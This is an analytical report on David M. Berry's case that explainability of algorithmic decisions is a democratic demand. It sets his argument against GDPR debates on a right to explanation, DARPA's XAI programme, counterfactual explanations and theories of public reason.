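# David M. Berry on explainability as a democratic and political demand

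## Critical theory, explainable AI and the GDPR: where the argument began, to 2019

Explainability is the ability of a computer system, or of the people who run it, to give the reasons for a decision. It matters because banks, courts, welfare offices and employers use software to help decide who gets a loan, bail, a benefit or a job interview, and the people affected often cannot find out why. David M. Berry, Professor of Digital Humanities at the University of Sussex, treats explainability as a political problem, while computer scientists mostly treat it as an engineering one. He argues that citizens are entitled to demand that institutions explain the technologies they use, and that no software feature can meet that demand by itself. He makes this case mainly in the chapter *Explanatory Publics* (2023), which first appeared in 2021, and the article *The Explainability Turn* (2023).

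Berry came to the question through critical theory, the tradition of social criticism that Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and others built up around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. He later cited his book *The Philosophy of Software* (2011) as an early discussion of one of his main points, that technical accounts of software need the interpretive understanding practised in the humanities. *Critical Theory and the Digital* (2014) applies the Frankfurt School's ideas to computing. In *Questions of Digital Power and the Reanimation of Critical Theory*, a conversation about that book with the sociologist David Beer, he complained that media scholars looked too much at screens and too little at the code beneath them, and he named "opacity" as a political and technical concept that continued to interest him. In 2019 he took up a fellowship for a project called "Critical Theory,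 Artificial Intelligence and Explainability". Normative Orders, a research cluster at Goethe University Frankfurt, records two short stays, in September and November, in cooperation with the legal theorist Klaus Günther. He lived at the Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften, an institute for advanced study in nearby Bad Homburg, and lectured on the subject on 7 November.

In the project abstract, preserved on Normative Orders' *Prof. David M. Berry* (2024), Berry proposed to study explainability "as a normative justification and as a technical project" and to add a notion of "understandability". The critical theory was in place before the democratic claim, and the abstract mentions neither democracy nor the GDPR.

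Berry also promised an "immanent critique" of smart technologies, which means judging a system by its own claims and concepts. If a lender advertises its scoring software as objective, an immanent critic tests whether it is objective and, if it isn't, asks who gains from the gap between the claim and the practice. Berry applies this method to explainability. Legislators and developers offer explanation as a way to overcome public distrust of automated decisions, so he asks what an explanation would have to be to do that.

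Berry takes the idea of the public sphere, the space in which citizens debate common affairs and hold power to account, from Jürgen Habermas, the Frankfurt School's best-known heir. Habermas wrote its history in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), and the 2019 abstract echoes that title when it ends with a "structural transformation of the informational and cognitive capacity of societies". Citizens need to understand what they are debating, and software makes this harder when it is a "black box", a device whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings are hidden.

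A system can be a black box because its owner keeps the code secret, or because it is so complex that even its builders cannot trace how it gets from input to output. Berry pays most attention to secrecy, and in the chapter he ties it to software property rights and to how technology firms make money. The engineers who took up explainability in the same years were working on the problem of complexity.

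### What DARPA asked for

In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI, or XAI, now the usual name for the whole research field. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), opens with a short history. Early AI programs reasoned by logical steps over symbols that a person could roughly read, and a trace of those steps could form the basis of an explanation. These programs were also expensive and brittle. Machine learning succeeded because the system builds its own internal model of the world from data, but people cannot easily read that model. This creates a tension between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning is often the most accurate method and the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which reach a result through a readable series of branching tests, are easy to explain but less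 accurate.

DARPA wanted more explainable models that kept a high level of predictive performance. It sketched some routes, without insisting on any of them:

- train deep networks so that the features they learn are ones a person can recognise;
- use kinds of model with a simpler or causal structure from the start;
- leave the original model alone, probe it as a black box, and infer a second, approximate model that people can understand.

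The explanations were for the person operating the system. DARPA's examples are an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm and a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous machine on future missions. A follow-up document, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), specifies a user who knows the subject area but is not an AI expert, and the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "future warfighters". In a 2017 update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, David Gunning, who ran the programme, listed what such a user should be able to ask: why the system did that and not something else, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Someone refused a loan would want to ask most of these questions too, but the user DARPA had in mind was much closer to the loan officer than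 to the applicant.

Berry somewhat blurs this difference. He repeats DARPA's list of what an explainable system should do, which is to give its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future, but he adds the purpose of strengthening "public accountability". DARPA's stated purpose is that users should understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage their machines. Berry also credits the European debate over data protection with the emergence of XAI, though he mentions the DARPA programme in a note. This seems to give Europe too much credit, since DARPA argued from military need and cited work on explainable systems going back to 1975.

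### What the GDPR contains

The European demand has its legal text in the General Data Protection Regulation, GDPR for short, which the EU adopted in April 2016 and which has applied since May 2018. It regulates what a "controller" (the company or authority that determines why and how to process personal data) may do with information about a "data subject" (the person whom the information concerns). These are the passages that bear on explanation:

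- **Article 22.** Under *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, for decisions that a law authorises, and for explicit consent. Where the controller relies on contract or consent, it must offer safeguards: at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and a chance to contest the decision. The article does not mention explanation.
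- **Articles 13 to 15.** Controllers must tell people that such automated decision-making exists and give them, in the words of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with its significance and envisaged consequences. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when the data come from elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for access.
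- **Recital 71.** This passage repeats the safeguards of Article 22 and adds one more, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Those words appear nowhere else in the Regulation.

A recital is a numbered passage at the start of an EU act that gives the reasons for the articles that follow. According to EUPATI's glossary entry *Recital (EU)*, recitals can help to interpret an ambiguous article but do not bind as the articles do. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97), as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the act's actual provisions. So a person turned down by a bank's software cannot rely on Recital 71 alone, and needs a binding article that, properly read, gives her what the recital describes.

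### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument in 2016 with a paper stating that the GDPR creates a "right to explanation". Selbst and Powles write in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that Goodman and Flaxman did not elaborate much. But within months researchers, government bodies and journalists were repeating the phrase.

The rebuttal came from Oxford in 2017. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, separate two things a person might want explained. One is system functionality: the general logic of the system, the types of data it considers, the consequences it may have. The other is the specific decision: the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result. They also separate explanations by timing. Before a credit-scoring system has scored anyone,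 the provider can describe only how it works in general. Afterwards the provider could also tell an applicant which of her data counted and with what weight. (Simple linear models are an exception. Where the provider discloses one in full, people can in principle predict the reasons for their own result in advance.)

Wachter and colleagues then examine the possible legal bases for a right to explanation. Article 22 does not mention explanation, Recital 71 is not binding, and Articles 13 and 14 impose duties to notify. Article 15 comes closest, but on their reading it covers only system functionality. They conclude that the GDPR gives only a limited "right to be informed". They also point out that an earlier draft included a right to have specific decisions explained, which the legislators seem to have left out of the final text on purpose. They argue that even if Recital 71 were binding,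 it would cover only a narrow range of decisions, those made solely by machine and with legal or similarly significant effects.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought both papers had neglected the most relevant words in the law. Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, require *meaningful* information. Selbst and Powles argued that it must be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training. Under their functional test, the information must at least enable her to use her other rights. If she suspects discrimination, for instance, she must understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a claim. They considered this a right to explanation "whether one uses the phrase or not". If a technology cannot supply such information, nobody may use it for these decisions without changing or breaking the law.

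This quarrel is partly about words, since a right to be informed about a system's logic is already a right to one type of explanation. The substantive disagreement is over whether a person can learn the reasons for the decision in her own case. The text of Article 22 supports the sceptics. On Articles 13 to 15, Selbst and Powles seem to have the stronger argument, because information that leaves someone unable to contest a decision is hard to call meaningful. But their test was an argument about how authorities and courts *should* read the clause, and courts did not begin to issue rulings that bear on it until 2023.

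Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale called the two readings "model-based" explanation, which describes the system as a whole, and "subject-based" explanation, which shows how the system reached a decision from one person's particular facts. They doubted that either was the best remedy, and subtitled their 2017 article "Why a Right to an Explanation is Not the Remedy You Are Looking For" (as listed in Edwards (2020), *A Legal Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision Making?*). In the follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they granted that useful information about algorithms is more feasible than people commonly think, but saw a danger in that. Individual rights have tended to put an unreasonable burden on the average person, who must request the information and then work out what it means. The result may be a "transparency fallacy", the illusion of a remedy. They wanted more attention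 given to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

### Berry's reading

Berry writes that the GDPR creates "a new kind of subject", the data subject, who must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a machine. He infers that only a human may ask for an explanation. A firm could not use this right to question another firm's algorithm, and neither could a piece of software. He calls the result a "post-posthuman subjectivity", meaning that the law redraws a boundary between people, corporations and machines that many recent theorists had tried to dissolve. If only humans may ask for an explanation, it also has to be one that a human can understand.

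Berry's details are less reliable. Selbst and Powles note that the GDPR's clauses on automated decisions share language with the 1995 Data Protection Directive, so the subject is less new than he suggests. He also writes that Article 4 legally defines processing "through a computer algorithm", but the article defines processing as operations on personal data "whether or not by automated means".

Berry's main step is to argue, in the chapter, that explainability reaches beyond what the law grants. He sees in it a "normative potential" for a social right to explanation, which citizens may claim from institutions whatever the statute provides. In the later article, he writes of a "normative demand" rather than a "potential".

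The chapter gives weak legal support for this step. Berry writes that the regulation "creates the right" to obtain an explanation, and the words he quotes come from Recital 71. He cites Goodman and Flaxman in support and does not mention Wachter and colleagues. He reports, from Edwards and Veale, that it is unclear whether the right covers the model or the individual case, but that question only arises if the right exists. The article repeats the sentence about Recital 71 and adds notes in which Berry concedes a good deal. In one, he acknowledges that recitals are not binding but insists that they guide interpretation. In another, he sets out the case that there is only a right to be informed, and replies that it rests on "a rather narrow reading" of the recital and that other scholars contest it. Berry also cites Selbst and Powles but never works through the "meaningful information" clauses,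 which would have supported his claim better than the recital.

Berry's historical claim, that the GDPR set off a wider demand for explanation, survives this objection fairly well. It requires only that people *believed* they had a right to explanation, and the sceptics' own footnotes document how many did. Immanent critique needs only a public promise against which to judge the practice, not an enforceable right, and Recital 71 is such a promise. The legislators wrote explanation into the recital but left it out of Article 22, which arguably gives a critic more to work with than a clear legal right would have, although Berry does not make this argument.

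Another part of Berry's argument does depend on the law. In both texts he claims that the legal regime has forced designers to look for explanations good enough to provide "legal cover". If the sceptics are right, a general description of the system is enough for that, and designers are under much less pressure than he implies. Berry also uses the phrase "social right to explanation" inconsistently in the article, first for the GDPR right itself and then, in the same paragraph, for a demand that goes beyond legal rights. Only the wider sense can support his argument, because a right in the first sense depends on what the statute grants.

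Berry's wider sense of explainability would need its own grounds even if Selbst and Powles were right on every point. The GDPR gives individuals rights over decisions that significantly affect them and that no human took part in. A resident who has never applied for a flat but wants to question the software her city uses to allocate housing has no claim under Article 15, however it is read. Berry wants her to have standing too, so he has to argue from what a democracy owes its citizens.

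## The 2021 chapter: why a democracy needs citizens who can demand explanations

Berry sets out what a democracy owes its citizens in *Explanatory Publics*, but he puts the conclusion first. A polity counts as democratic, he writes in the opening paragraph, only if it ensures that its citizens can develop "a capacity for explanatory thought". Most of the chapter then describes the digital economy, and the reader has to piece the reasons together. They run roughly as follows:

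1. Computational capitalism, his name for an economy whose profits depend on software, data capture and automated decisions, hides how it makes its money.
2. It also needs people to trust it, so it has to justify itself in public.
3. Courts, lenders, insurers and welfare offices use software to turn people down, and those people cannot find out how it reached its result. Berry calls this an "explanatory deficit".
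4. Institutions that cannot explain themselves come to look remote and unchecked, and may face a legitimacy crisis.
5. A democracy must therefore give its citizens the capacity for explanatory thought, and with it the social right to explanation.

An explanatory public is a body of citizens who have this capacity and use it together to discuss, criticise and challenge computational systems. Berry thinks only such publics can decide how much computation a society can withstand.

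Berry argues most fully for the claim that the digital economy hides how it works. In the gig economy, he writes, customers see an endless supply of labour in an app, while workers are managed through pay, ratings and reviews, without a visible boss. In January 2020 he spent three hours trying to opt out of data collection on the Huffington Post's website, where he counted 29 listed companies and another 163 behind one of them. But Berry also claims that this economy *has to* hide, because people would find some of its profits "obscenely inegalitarian" if they saw where the money came from. He doesn't establish this, and some of his own evidence counts against it. He quotes the investor Peter Thiel recommending monopoly in print, and remarks on the candour of the Silicon Valley elite. If they can be this open without losing anything, concealment may be less necessary than Berry supposes.

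Berry also asserts the need for trust. This is plausible, but people keep using services they distrust when they cannot easily leave, and he says that opting out has become harder. He supports his claim of an explanatory deficit better, citing research on bail, credit and welfare, though he gives it only a sentence and does not follow any one person's case.

His example of scale is face recognition. He reports that police forces in at least ten EU countries use it, and that the French police can match camera footage against a file of 8 million people. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans 10,000 innocent people. If the same 1% error rate applies to innocent people, which the accuracy figure does not guarantee, the system will wrongly flag 100 of them as wanted. Even if the crowd also includes ten people who really are wanted, and the system catches them all, 100 of the 110 alarms, or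 91%, will be false.

Each of the hundred innocent people stopped could ask why the system picked her out. It would be true but nearly useless to answer that her face resembled a photograph. The question worth arguing about is whether the police should stop a hundred innocent people to find ten suspects, and that concerns everyone who might walk past the camera. Berry uses the figures mainly to show that mistakes are inevitable, but they are also the chapter's best case for giving the right to an explanation to the public as well as to individuals.

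Berry forecasts a legitimacy crisis, writing that institutions "might then begin to suffer" one, but he names none that has. "Legitimacy" is also ambiguous here. People may stop believing in an institution, or the institution may have no right to the power it exercises. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a paper on AI in medicine, distinguishes these. It argues that public acceptance does not make an authority legitimate, and that a lawful and effective authority can still lack a publicly defensible justification. Berry's forecast is mostly about belief, while his conclusion is about what citizens are entitled to. If belief were all that mattered, a good advertising campaign, like the one Berry says the technology industry is already running, would solve the problem.

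Berry would do better with a shorter argument that needs no premise about profits or trust. Citizens of a democracy must be able to question the institutions that govern them, and to do that they must understand how those institutions act. Institutions increasingly act through software, so a democracy has to make that software's role understandable. Berry's claims about capitalism would then explain why companies won't provide explanations voluntarily.

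### Bicycles for the mind

In 1981 Steve Jobs of Apple called computers "Bicycles for the Mind", because they amplify an ability that people already have. Berry grants that this might have been true in the 1980s. In his terms, augmentation extends a human capacity and automation replaces it, and he thinks computers have moved from augmenting thought to automating it as the business behind them changed. Search boxes now guess the question, and companies design pages that never stop scrolling in order to hold attention. (His term for building infrastructures that take over thinking in this way is infrasomatization.)

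The contrast between tools that replace thought and tools that extend it is too sharp, since a calculator replaces mental arithmetic and also extends what an engineer can do in an afternoon. But the contrast matters to the democratic argument, because explanatory thought is one of the capacities at risk. On Berry's account, software has begun to bypass the reasoning of the same citizens who are supposed to demand explanations. Apart from education, he does not say how they would start making those demands.

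He also expects the damage to fall unequally. Wealthier people can buy "better capacities for thought", while everyone else gets suggestions and nudges that serve the seller. He calls this "cognitive inequality", and it would harm any public debate meant to take place among equals. His evidence is thin. He points to the Amazon Kindle, which is cheaper with advertisements on its lock screen, but buyers of the cheaper version can read the same books. Paid chatbot tiers would be a better example, but they came after he wrote.

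Berry calls the outlook that sustains all this *neo-computationalism*. It is the belief that more computation will solve social problems, held by people who build systems that make those problems worse and who partly know it. Berry draws here on the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described modern cynicism as "enlightened false consciousness", in which a person sees through an arrangement and goes along with it anyway. A programmer may dislike surveillance and still write the code that collects the data. Neo-computationalists also focus on a computer's interface and results, and accept ignorance of the rest in exchange for "smart" services. When a result is unjust, they look for better data. Berry is critical of this response and finds corporate data ethics "toothless". He cites no interviews with software workers or surveys of them, so readers have to judge the diagnosis by how plausible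 they find it.

Berry contrasts this with a "left computationalism". The label alludes to Hegel's followers, who split after his death over whether his ideas supported or undermined the existing order. A left computationalist would presumably keep using computers but change the economy around them. Berry holds that today's information economy owes its profits to intellectual property law and data monopolies, so different laws might produce a different economy. Beyond this, he says only that left computationalism would need education and the "capacity-building of explanatory publics", without proposing a curriculum or a law.

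### How far this is an argument about public reason

Public reason is the idea that political power must rest on reasons that citizens can share or assess. John Rawls gave it its best-known form in *Political Liberalism* (1993), and Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) applies it to algorithms. On this view, rules that bind everyone must rest on grounds that all reasonable people in the society share, not on beliefs that some of them reasonably reject.

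Berry writes about justification and legitimacy, and he thinks institutions owe citizens reasons, but he does not cite Rawls or set a test for which reasons are good enough. His sources on the public appear in a single endnote: Habermas's history of the public sphere, Seyla Benhabib's *Situating the Self*, and Oskar Negt and Alexander Kluge's *Public Sphere and Experience*, which compares a bourgeois public sphere with a proletarian one. He discusses none of them at length. Habermas later wrote a theory of justification that philosophers often group with Rawls's, but Berry cites the early history. His argument is therefore mainly about who can take part in public questioning, and much less about what would count as a satisfactory answer.

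This matters once someone gives an explanation. Suppose a city's housing office says that its software puts families from one district last because this saves money. A Rawlsian can ask whether those families could reasonably accept that reason, while Berry can say only that the public should discuss it. That may be enough if standards ought to come from public discussion, but he would have to argue for that view, and he doesn't.

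### Other routes to a duty to explain

Four other scholars have worked on related topics. None of them discusses Berry, and his chapter does not cite them, so the comparisons here are this report's own.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Good ends are not enough to justify it. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, and citizens need to be able to tell whether they do. Lazar imagines a town that chooses a hundred litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish. She was chosen but cannot prove it, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. People who govern through computers must therefore be able to explain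 their decisions, and they owe these explanations mainly to the whole community that authorises them.

That gives standing to the resident who wants to question the housing software but has never applied for a flat. It also does not depend on any view of capitalism. Lazar would object to opaque power even if it served good ends, just as one can object to a wise dictator, whereas Berry's argument relies on the claim that companies have something discreditable to hide. But Lazar's duty is narrower, since it falls on those who govern, meaning those who set and enforce an institution's norms. He counts social media companies among them, but it is hard to see how the maker of an e-reader would qualify, and Berry wants explanations from the whole computational economy.

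The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, asks what such an explanation should contain to give citizens power. She is wary of counterfactual explanations, which identify changes that would have led to a different decision. If a child-protection system told parents that they could get their child back by moving house or giving up alcohol, the parents would have little choice but to obey and could not question the advice. She is also wary of publishing a model's technical details, because only experts can read them, and many of them work for the companies that build the systems.

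She wants officials to give "system-level justifications", which explain what the system is for, what it optimises, how well it does so, and who gains and loses by it. The public judges these justifications by standards it settles politically. One of her examples is the algorithm the British government used to predict A-level grades after the 2020 exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages, and people could then trace the result to those choices. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

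According to Pamuk, the algorithm broke no law and also met Lazar's procedural standards, which she takes as a sign that those standards are too legalistic. This seems a little unfair, because Lazar treats the question of good ends separately and wants officials to disclose the value judgements inside a system so that citizens can object to them. But Pamuk is right that the anger was about fairness between state and private schools, which a check for legal discrimination would not have detected. She also provides the defence Berry needs for leaving standards to the public. She argues against Binns that a standard of reasonableness beyond political dispute turns citizens into passive recipients of justifications.

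Michael Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that public reason applies to AI but denies that it requires explainable AI. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that organisations should have a legal duty to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. Da Silva replies that doctors have long used lithium and aspirin without understanding precisely how they work. Trials, safety reviews and professional standards justified using those drugs, and he thinks they can also justify using at least lower-risk medical AI. In his view, public reason requires reasons for *permitting* a tool, and a regulator can give those without knowing how the tool works inside.

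Berry could accept a good deal of this, since a reason for permitting a tool is also an explanation from an institution. But he and Da Silva differ over who has to be satisfied, because Da Silva relies on expert bodies that are open to review, while Berry wants citizens who can question the experts. Medicine is also a favourable case for Da Silva. As Lazar points out, trials can show whether a treatment works, and doctors and patients mostly want the same thing. By contrast, if a judge denies a man bail because software predicts that he will be rearrested, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

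Even in medicine, whether AI must be explainable is an open question. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews 34 publications and finds no consensus. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness makes explainability indispensable when allocating scarce resources such as donor organs, while Da Silva thinks opaque systems can meet the usual standard for rationing.

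Eugenia Stamboliev (2023), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, is closest to Berry in outlook. She discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm between 2013 and 2019 to look for likely fraud. It discriminated against people without Dutch nationality and against dual nationals. The authorities wrongly demanded money from thousands of caregivers and drove many into poverty, and the government eventually resigned. Stamboliev thinks explanations might have helped officials step in earlier, but she doubts they would have changed much for the families, who had no way to stop the system. She is therefore less concerned with making algorithms transparent than with giving citizens a say before a system goes into use. She writes that in Austria, opposition from the media and campaign groups kept an algorithm for sorting jobseekers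 from going into use. If she is right, explanations are most useful to people who can also refuse a system, and Berry's social right needs some such power alongside it.

### Whether it could work

Berry says that citizens can demand explanations from institutions and from "the digital technologies that they use". Software cannot owe anyone an explanation, so a person has to answer for it, but Berry doesn't specify in the chapter who that person is or where they would have to answer. Other writers have addressed this for public bodies. Pamuk would put the duty on the officials who buy and use a system, and on its designers for some of their choices. They would answer to legislatures, public hearings and deliberative bodies, and as a last resort to protesters. Where secrecy matters, as in the armed forces, Lazar would have them explain themselves to elected representatives in a secure setting.

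Private companies are a harder case, and they are Berry's main target, whereas Pamuk deals with governments. Stamboliev concedes that citizens may find it harder to make such demands of corporate AI, and that she cannot say who would govern the literacy she proposes. Berry could best reply that people often claim a right before any institution exists to honour it, as campaigners for women's suffrage did for decades. The comparison is fair but limited, because those campaigners could say exactly which law they wanted.

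Citizens may also lack time and expertise. Berry spent three hours on the privacy settings of one website, and few people would have kept going that long. Edwards and Veale had already warned that individual rights over data leave too much of the work to the individual. A collective right can reduce this burden because not everyone has to exercise it. Lazar asks only that a "reasonably competent" citizen be able to check whether officials are using their power properly, and that an explanation be available on request. Journalists, unions and researchers can do most of the checking. Not every question needs technical skill, either. People could see that the A-level algorithm had favoured private schools without understanding its statistics.

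This reply has limits. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about the software it uses to screen reports of child maltreatment. Researchers have studied it and disagree about whether it is biased by race or against the poor, but Pamuk notes that the dispute has stayed among experts. She blames this on the lack of a public justification from county officials, but admits that justifications achieve little without an engaged audience and some way to sanction office-holders. Berry's whole scheme therefore depends on the education he appeals to, and he says very little about it.

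The last objection is that human institutions are opaque too. A judge may not know why she believes one witness and not another, so it can seem arbitrary to demand more of a machine. Lazar answers that a court can account for its decision without anyone reading the judge's mind. It can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated like cases alike, and those who run an automated system can in principle do the same. Berry could also answer that his right extends beyond computers. He wants citizens who can question "ideas, practices, and institutions" generally, which would include an opaque welfare office.

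This answer weakens his argument, because if offices gave bad reasons long before they had software, computation did not create the explanatory deficit. But software extends the reach of a single decision. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that informs decisions in US courts about whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that makes it could tell the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, and the change could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. No single judge ever had that much influence over other judges' bail decisions, so the public has more reason to ask the company why it chose its definition.

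## The critique of technical explanation, 2020 to 2023

A company could explain its bail software with a formula, a diagram or a worked case and still not give its reasons for choosing one definition of fairness over another. Berry thinks research on explainable AI generally has this weakness. He developed the criticism in a 2020 conference abstract, *The Explainability Turn Critical Digital Humanities and Explanation*, and then in the chapter and the later article. In the abstract he writes that explainability "cannot be a mere technical response" to automated decisions, and he does not mention the GDPR.

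### What counts as an explanation

Berry starts from a model by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who divide an explanation into two parts. The *explanandum* is the statement of what needs explaining. The *explanans* is the set of statements that account for it, namely general laws and particular conditions. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, and the explanans must be testable. In one of their examples, the mercury in a thermometer plunged into hot water dips before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, leaving the mercury more room. The laws of heat and expansion, together with the facts about this thermometer, entail the dip.

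Berry thinks this model fits automated decisions badly. He writes that it explains regularities, while a refused applicant wants a "singular explanation" of one decision. That is less of an obstacle than he suggests, since the dip in the thermometer is a single event too. He also says that computer systems behave purposively, so an explanation has to include goals.

He only hints at a stronger reason. In a way the model fits software perfectly, because a lender's rule and an applicant's data together entail the result. But someone chose how much a borrower has to earn, which isn't true of how much mercury expands when it warms. The deduction can be flawless and still leave out that choice, which the applicant would want to dispute.

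Explaining a system by its goals can also mislead. Berry's example is "machine behaviour", a programme that Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed in 2019 for studying machines much as biologists study animals. People know purposes from their own lives, so an account in terms of purposes feels like understanding, but Hempel and Oppenheim had warned that it may be "a mere metaphor". If a bank says its credit model "wanted to avoid risk", for example, the applicant has nothing to check.

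Berry is a little hard on Rahwan and colleagues here. The passage he quotes from them is about the function that a machine's behaviour serves "for particular human stakeholders", which directs attention to people rather than to the machine's supposed motives. His own best example also directs attention to people. He reports that Mercedes-Benz proposed to program self-driving cars to save their occupants even if more pedestrians died. This goal is literal, because a company would have chosen it, and citizens can ask the company how it values the lives involved.

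### Products, processes and the walk

Berry takes from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben a distinction between explanation as an act and explanation as the result of that act. One can ask who performed the act, for whose benefit and whether anyone interrupted it, and whether anyone knows the result. Berry calls the result an "explanatory product", and his examples are a high-level diagram, a technical description and a list of counterfactuals. He complains that such products are static and may not explain why anyone made the decision. He wants more attention to the explanatory process, and proposes in the chapter that a public should be able to "walk" through a contentious decision step by step and then discuss whether it was acceptable.

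Berry uses "process" for two different things in the chapter. In Ruben's distinction between process and product, the process is the activity of explaining, which happens between people. Berry also uses the word for the computation itself, of which he wants "a dynamic representation". An animation of the computation would still be a product if nobody could stop it and ask a question.

A refused loan can illustrate the different explanations. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, sketches a deliberately crude lending rule. The lender approves anyone who earns more than €5,000 a month, or more than €3,000 with no debt, and refuses everyone else. An applicant who earns €3,400 a month and owes €200 on a credit card would be refused.

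1. A counterfactual explanation would tell her that the lender would have approved the loan if she had owed nothing, or if she had earned more than €5,000. She now knows that she should pay off the €200.
2. A walk through the steps would show that she failed the first test, because €3,400 is below €5,000, and then the second, because she had a debt. It would also show everybody else how odd the rule is. It takes no account of the size of a debt, and it ignores the debts of higher earners altogether. Someone who earns €5,100 and owes €80,000 gets the loan.
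3. The remaining question is who chose these criteria, and why. An analyst may have derived the €5,000 from records of past defaults, or a manager may have picked it to attract richer customers. Nothing in the rule settles this, so somebody at the bank has to answer.

Berry expects the walk to let a public challenge the "normative assumptions" behind a decision, but it could follow every step of this rule without learning why the threshold is €5,000. Someone who can speak for the bank must therefore be present, as Pamuk's officials would have to speak for a government.

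The walk also suits some systems much better than others. The lending rule is a small decision tree, and Robbins points out that such models need no special method of explanation. A system that has learned from data may combine millions of numbers, and the public would learn very little from watching it do so. The public could instead walk through the choices people made about the training data, the outcome to predict and the score that counts as a pass. Berry doesn't suggest this, but it may be the only version of the walk that works for the systems that worry people most.

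### The quarrel over counterfactuals

Berry's sharpest attack on a technical method is in an endnote to the article, where he criticises the counterfactual explanations proposed by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have offered her one at £45,000. Berry objects that this avoids explaining the algorithm and makes the individual responsible for changing the outcome. To him it looks like a way for companies to escape their social responsibilities.

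Wachter and colleagues argue that a person affected by a decision can understand it, contest it, and get a better result next time, all without seeing inside the system. Some modern networks have more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds about seven items, so a full account might be no use to her. A program can instead search for a small change to her data that would have changed the result. Companies have less reason to resist this, because they can keep their trade secrets.

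The proposal is also more demanding than Berry's note suggests. Wachter and colleagues want companies to give counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even when a human took part in the decision. This goes well beyond the GDPR.

One of their experiments also counts against him. They computed counterfactuals for a model that predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. One Black student would have had an average predicted score if her exam mark had been 33.5 instead of 28 *and* she had been white. She cannot act on that, but a counterfactual like this is evidence that the prediction depended on race, which the institution would have to answer for.

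Still, Berry has found a real gap. Wachter and colleagues write that knowing why a system treats income as relevant "may be desirable" but is "not absolutely necessary" for contesting a decision based on income. This is true if the applicant's complaint is that the bank recorded her income wrongly, but the counterfactual doesn't help her if she thinks the threshold is unfair. In the illustration, she would learn about her €200 but not about the borrower who owes €80,000.

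They also recommend the method to companies as "minimally burdensome", and Berry notes their concession that counterfactuals "may be insufficient in themselves". A counterfactual seems fine as a first answer to a refused applicant, and Berry's objection is strong only against a company or regulator that treats it as the final answer.

### Two hidden assumptions

Berry finds two theories behind explainability that its supporters rarely spell out. One is that every computational process can be explained in ordinary language or symbols. The other is a theory of the human mind, that the person receiving the explanation has the knowledge and skill to understand it.

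Berry doesn't quote any XAI researcher who holds the first theory in this strong form, and some plainly don't hold it. Among his opponents, Wachter and colleagues share his doubt. They say it is unclear whether humanly comprehensible information about the logic of a particular decision "can ever exist", and they propose counterfactuals partly for that reason.

The second assumption is more open to criticism. Any practical explanation leaves out whatever the designer expects the recipient to know already. Berry calls this a partial explanation. If nobody can give the full account, he argues, designers may be tempted to settle for one that is "good enough", or for one that persuades people without informing them. The bank could tell the applicant that it refused her "to protect customers from unaffordable borrowing". She might accept this, although the rule doesn't take into account whether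 she can afford the repayments.

An applicant refused by a bank could challenge the explanation she is given, but she would then need an explanation of that explanation, and so on without end. Berry calls this "explainability regress" and does not resolve it, saying that it is hard to know the limits until cases test them. He also quotes the philosopher Michael Scriven, for whom the right description is one that fills a particular gap in someone's understanding. On that view, the regress can end when the gap closes. But the bank and the applicant may disagree about whether it has closed, so a court or regulator would have to decide.

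### Understandability

Berry's remedy is the "understandability" he proposed in 2019, by which he means the kind of interpretive understanding practised in the humanities. A causal account of the lending rule would trace how the inputs led to a refusal, while an interpretive one would presumably describe what the bank means by a good borrower, where that idea came from, and how it looks to someone the bank turns away. Berry wants digital humanists, who know both software and interpretation, to develop this as a research programme. In his abstract, he notes that people who want to challenge an explanation need expertise that is not readily available.

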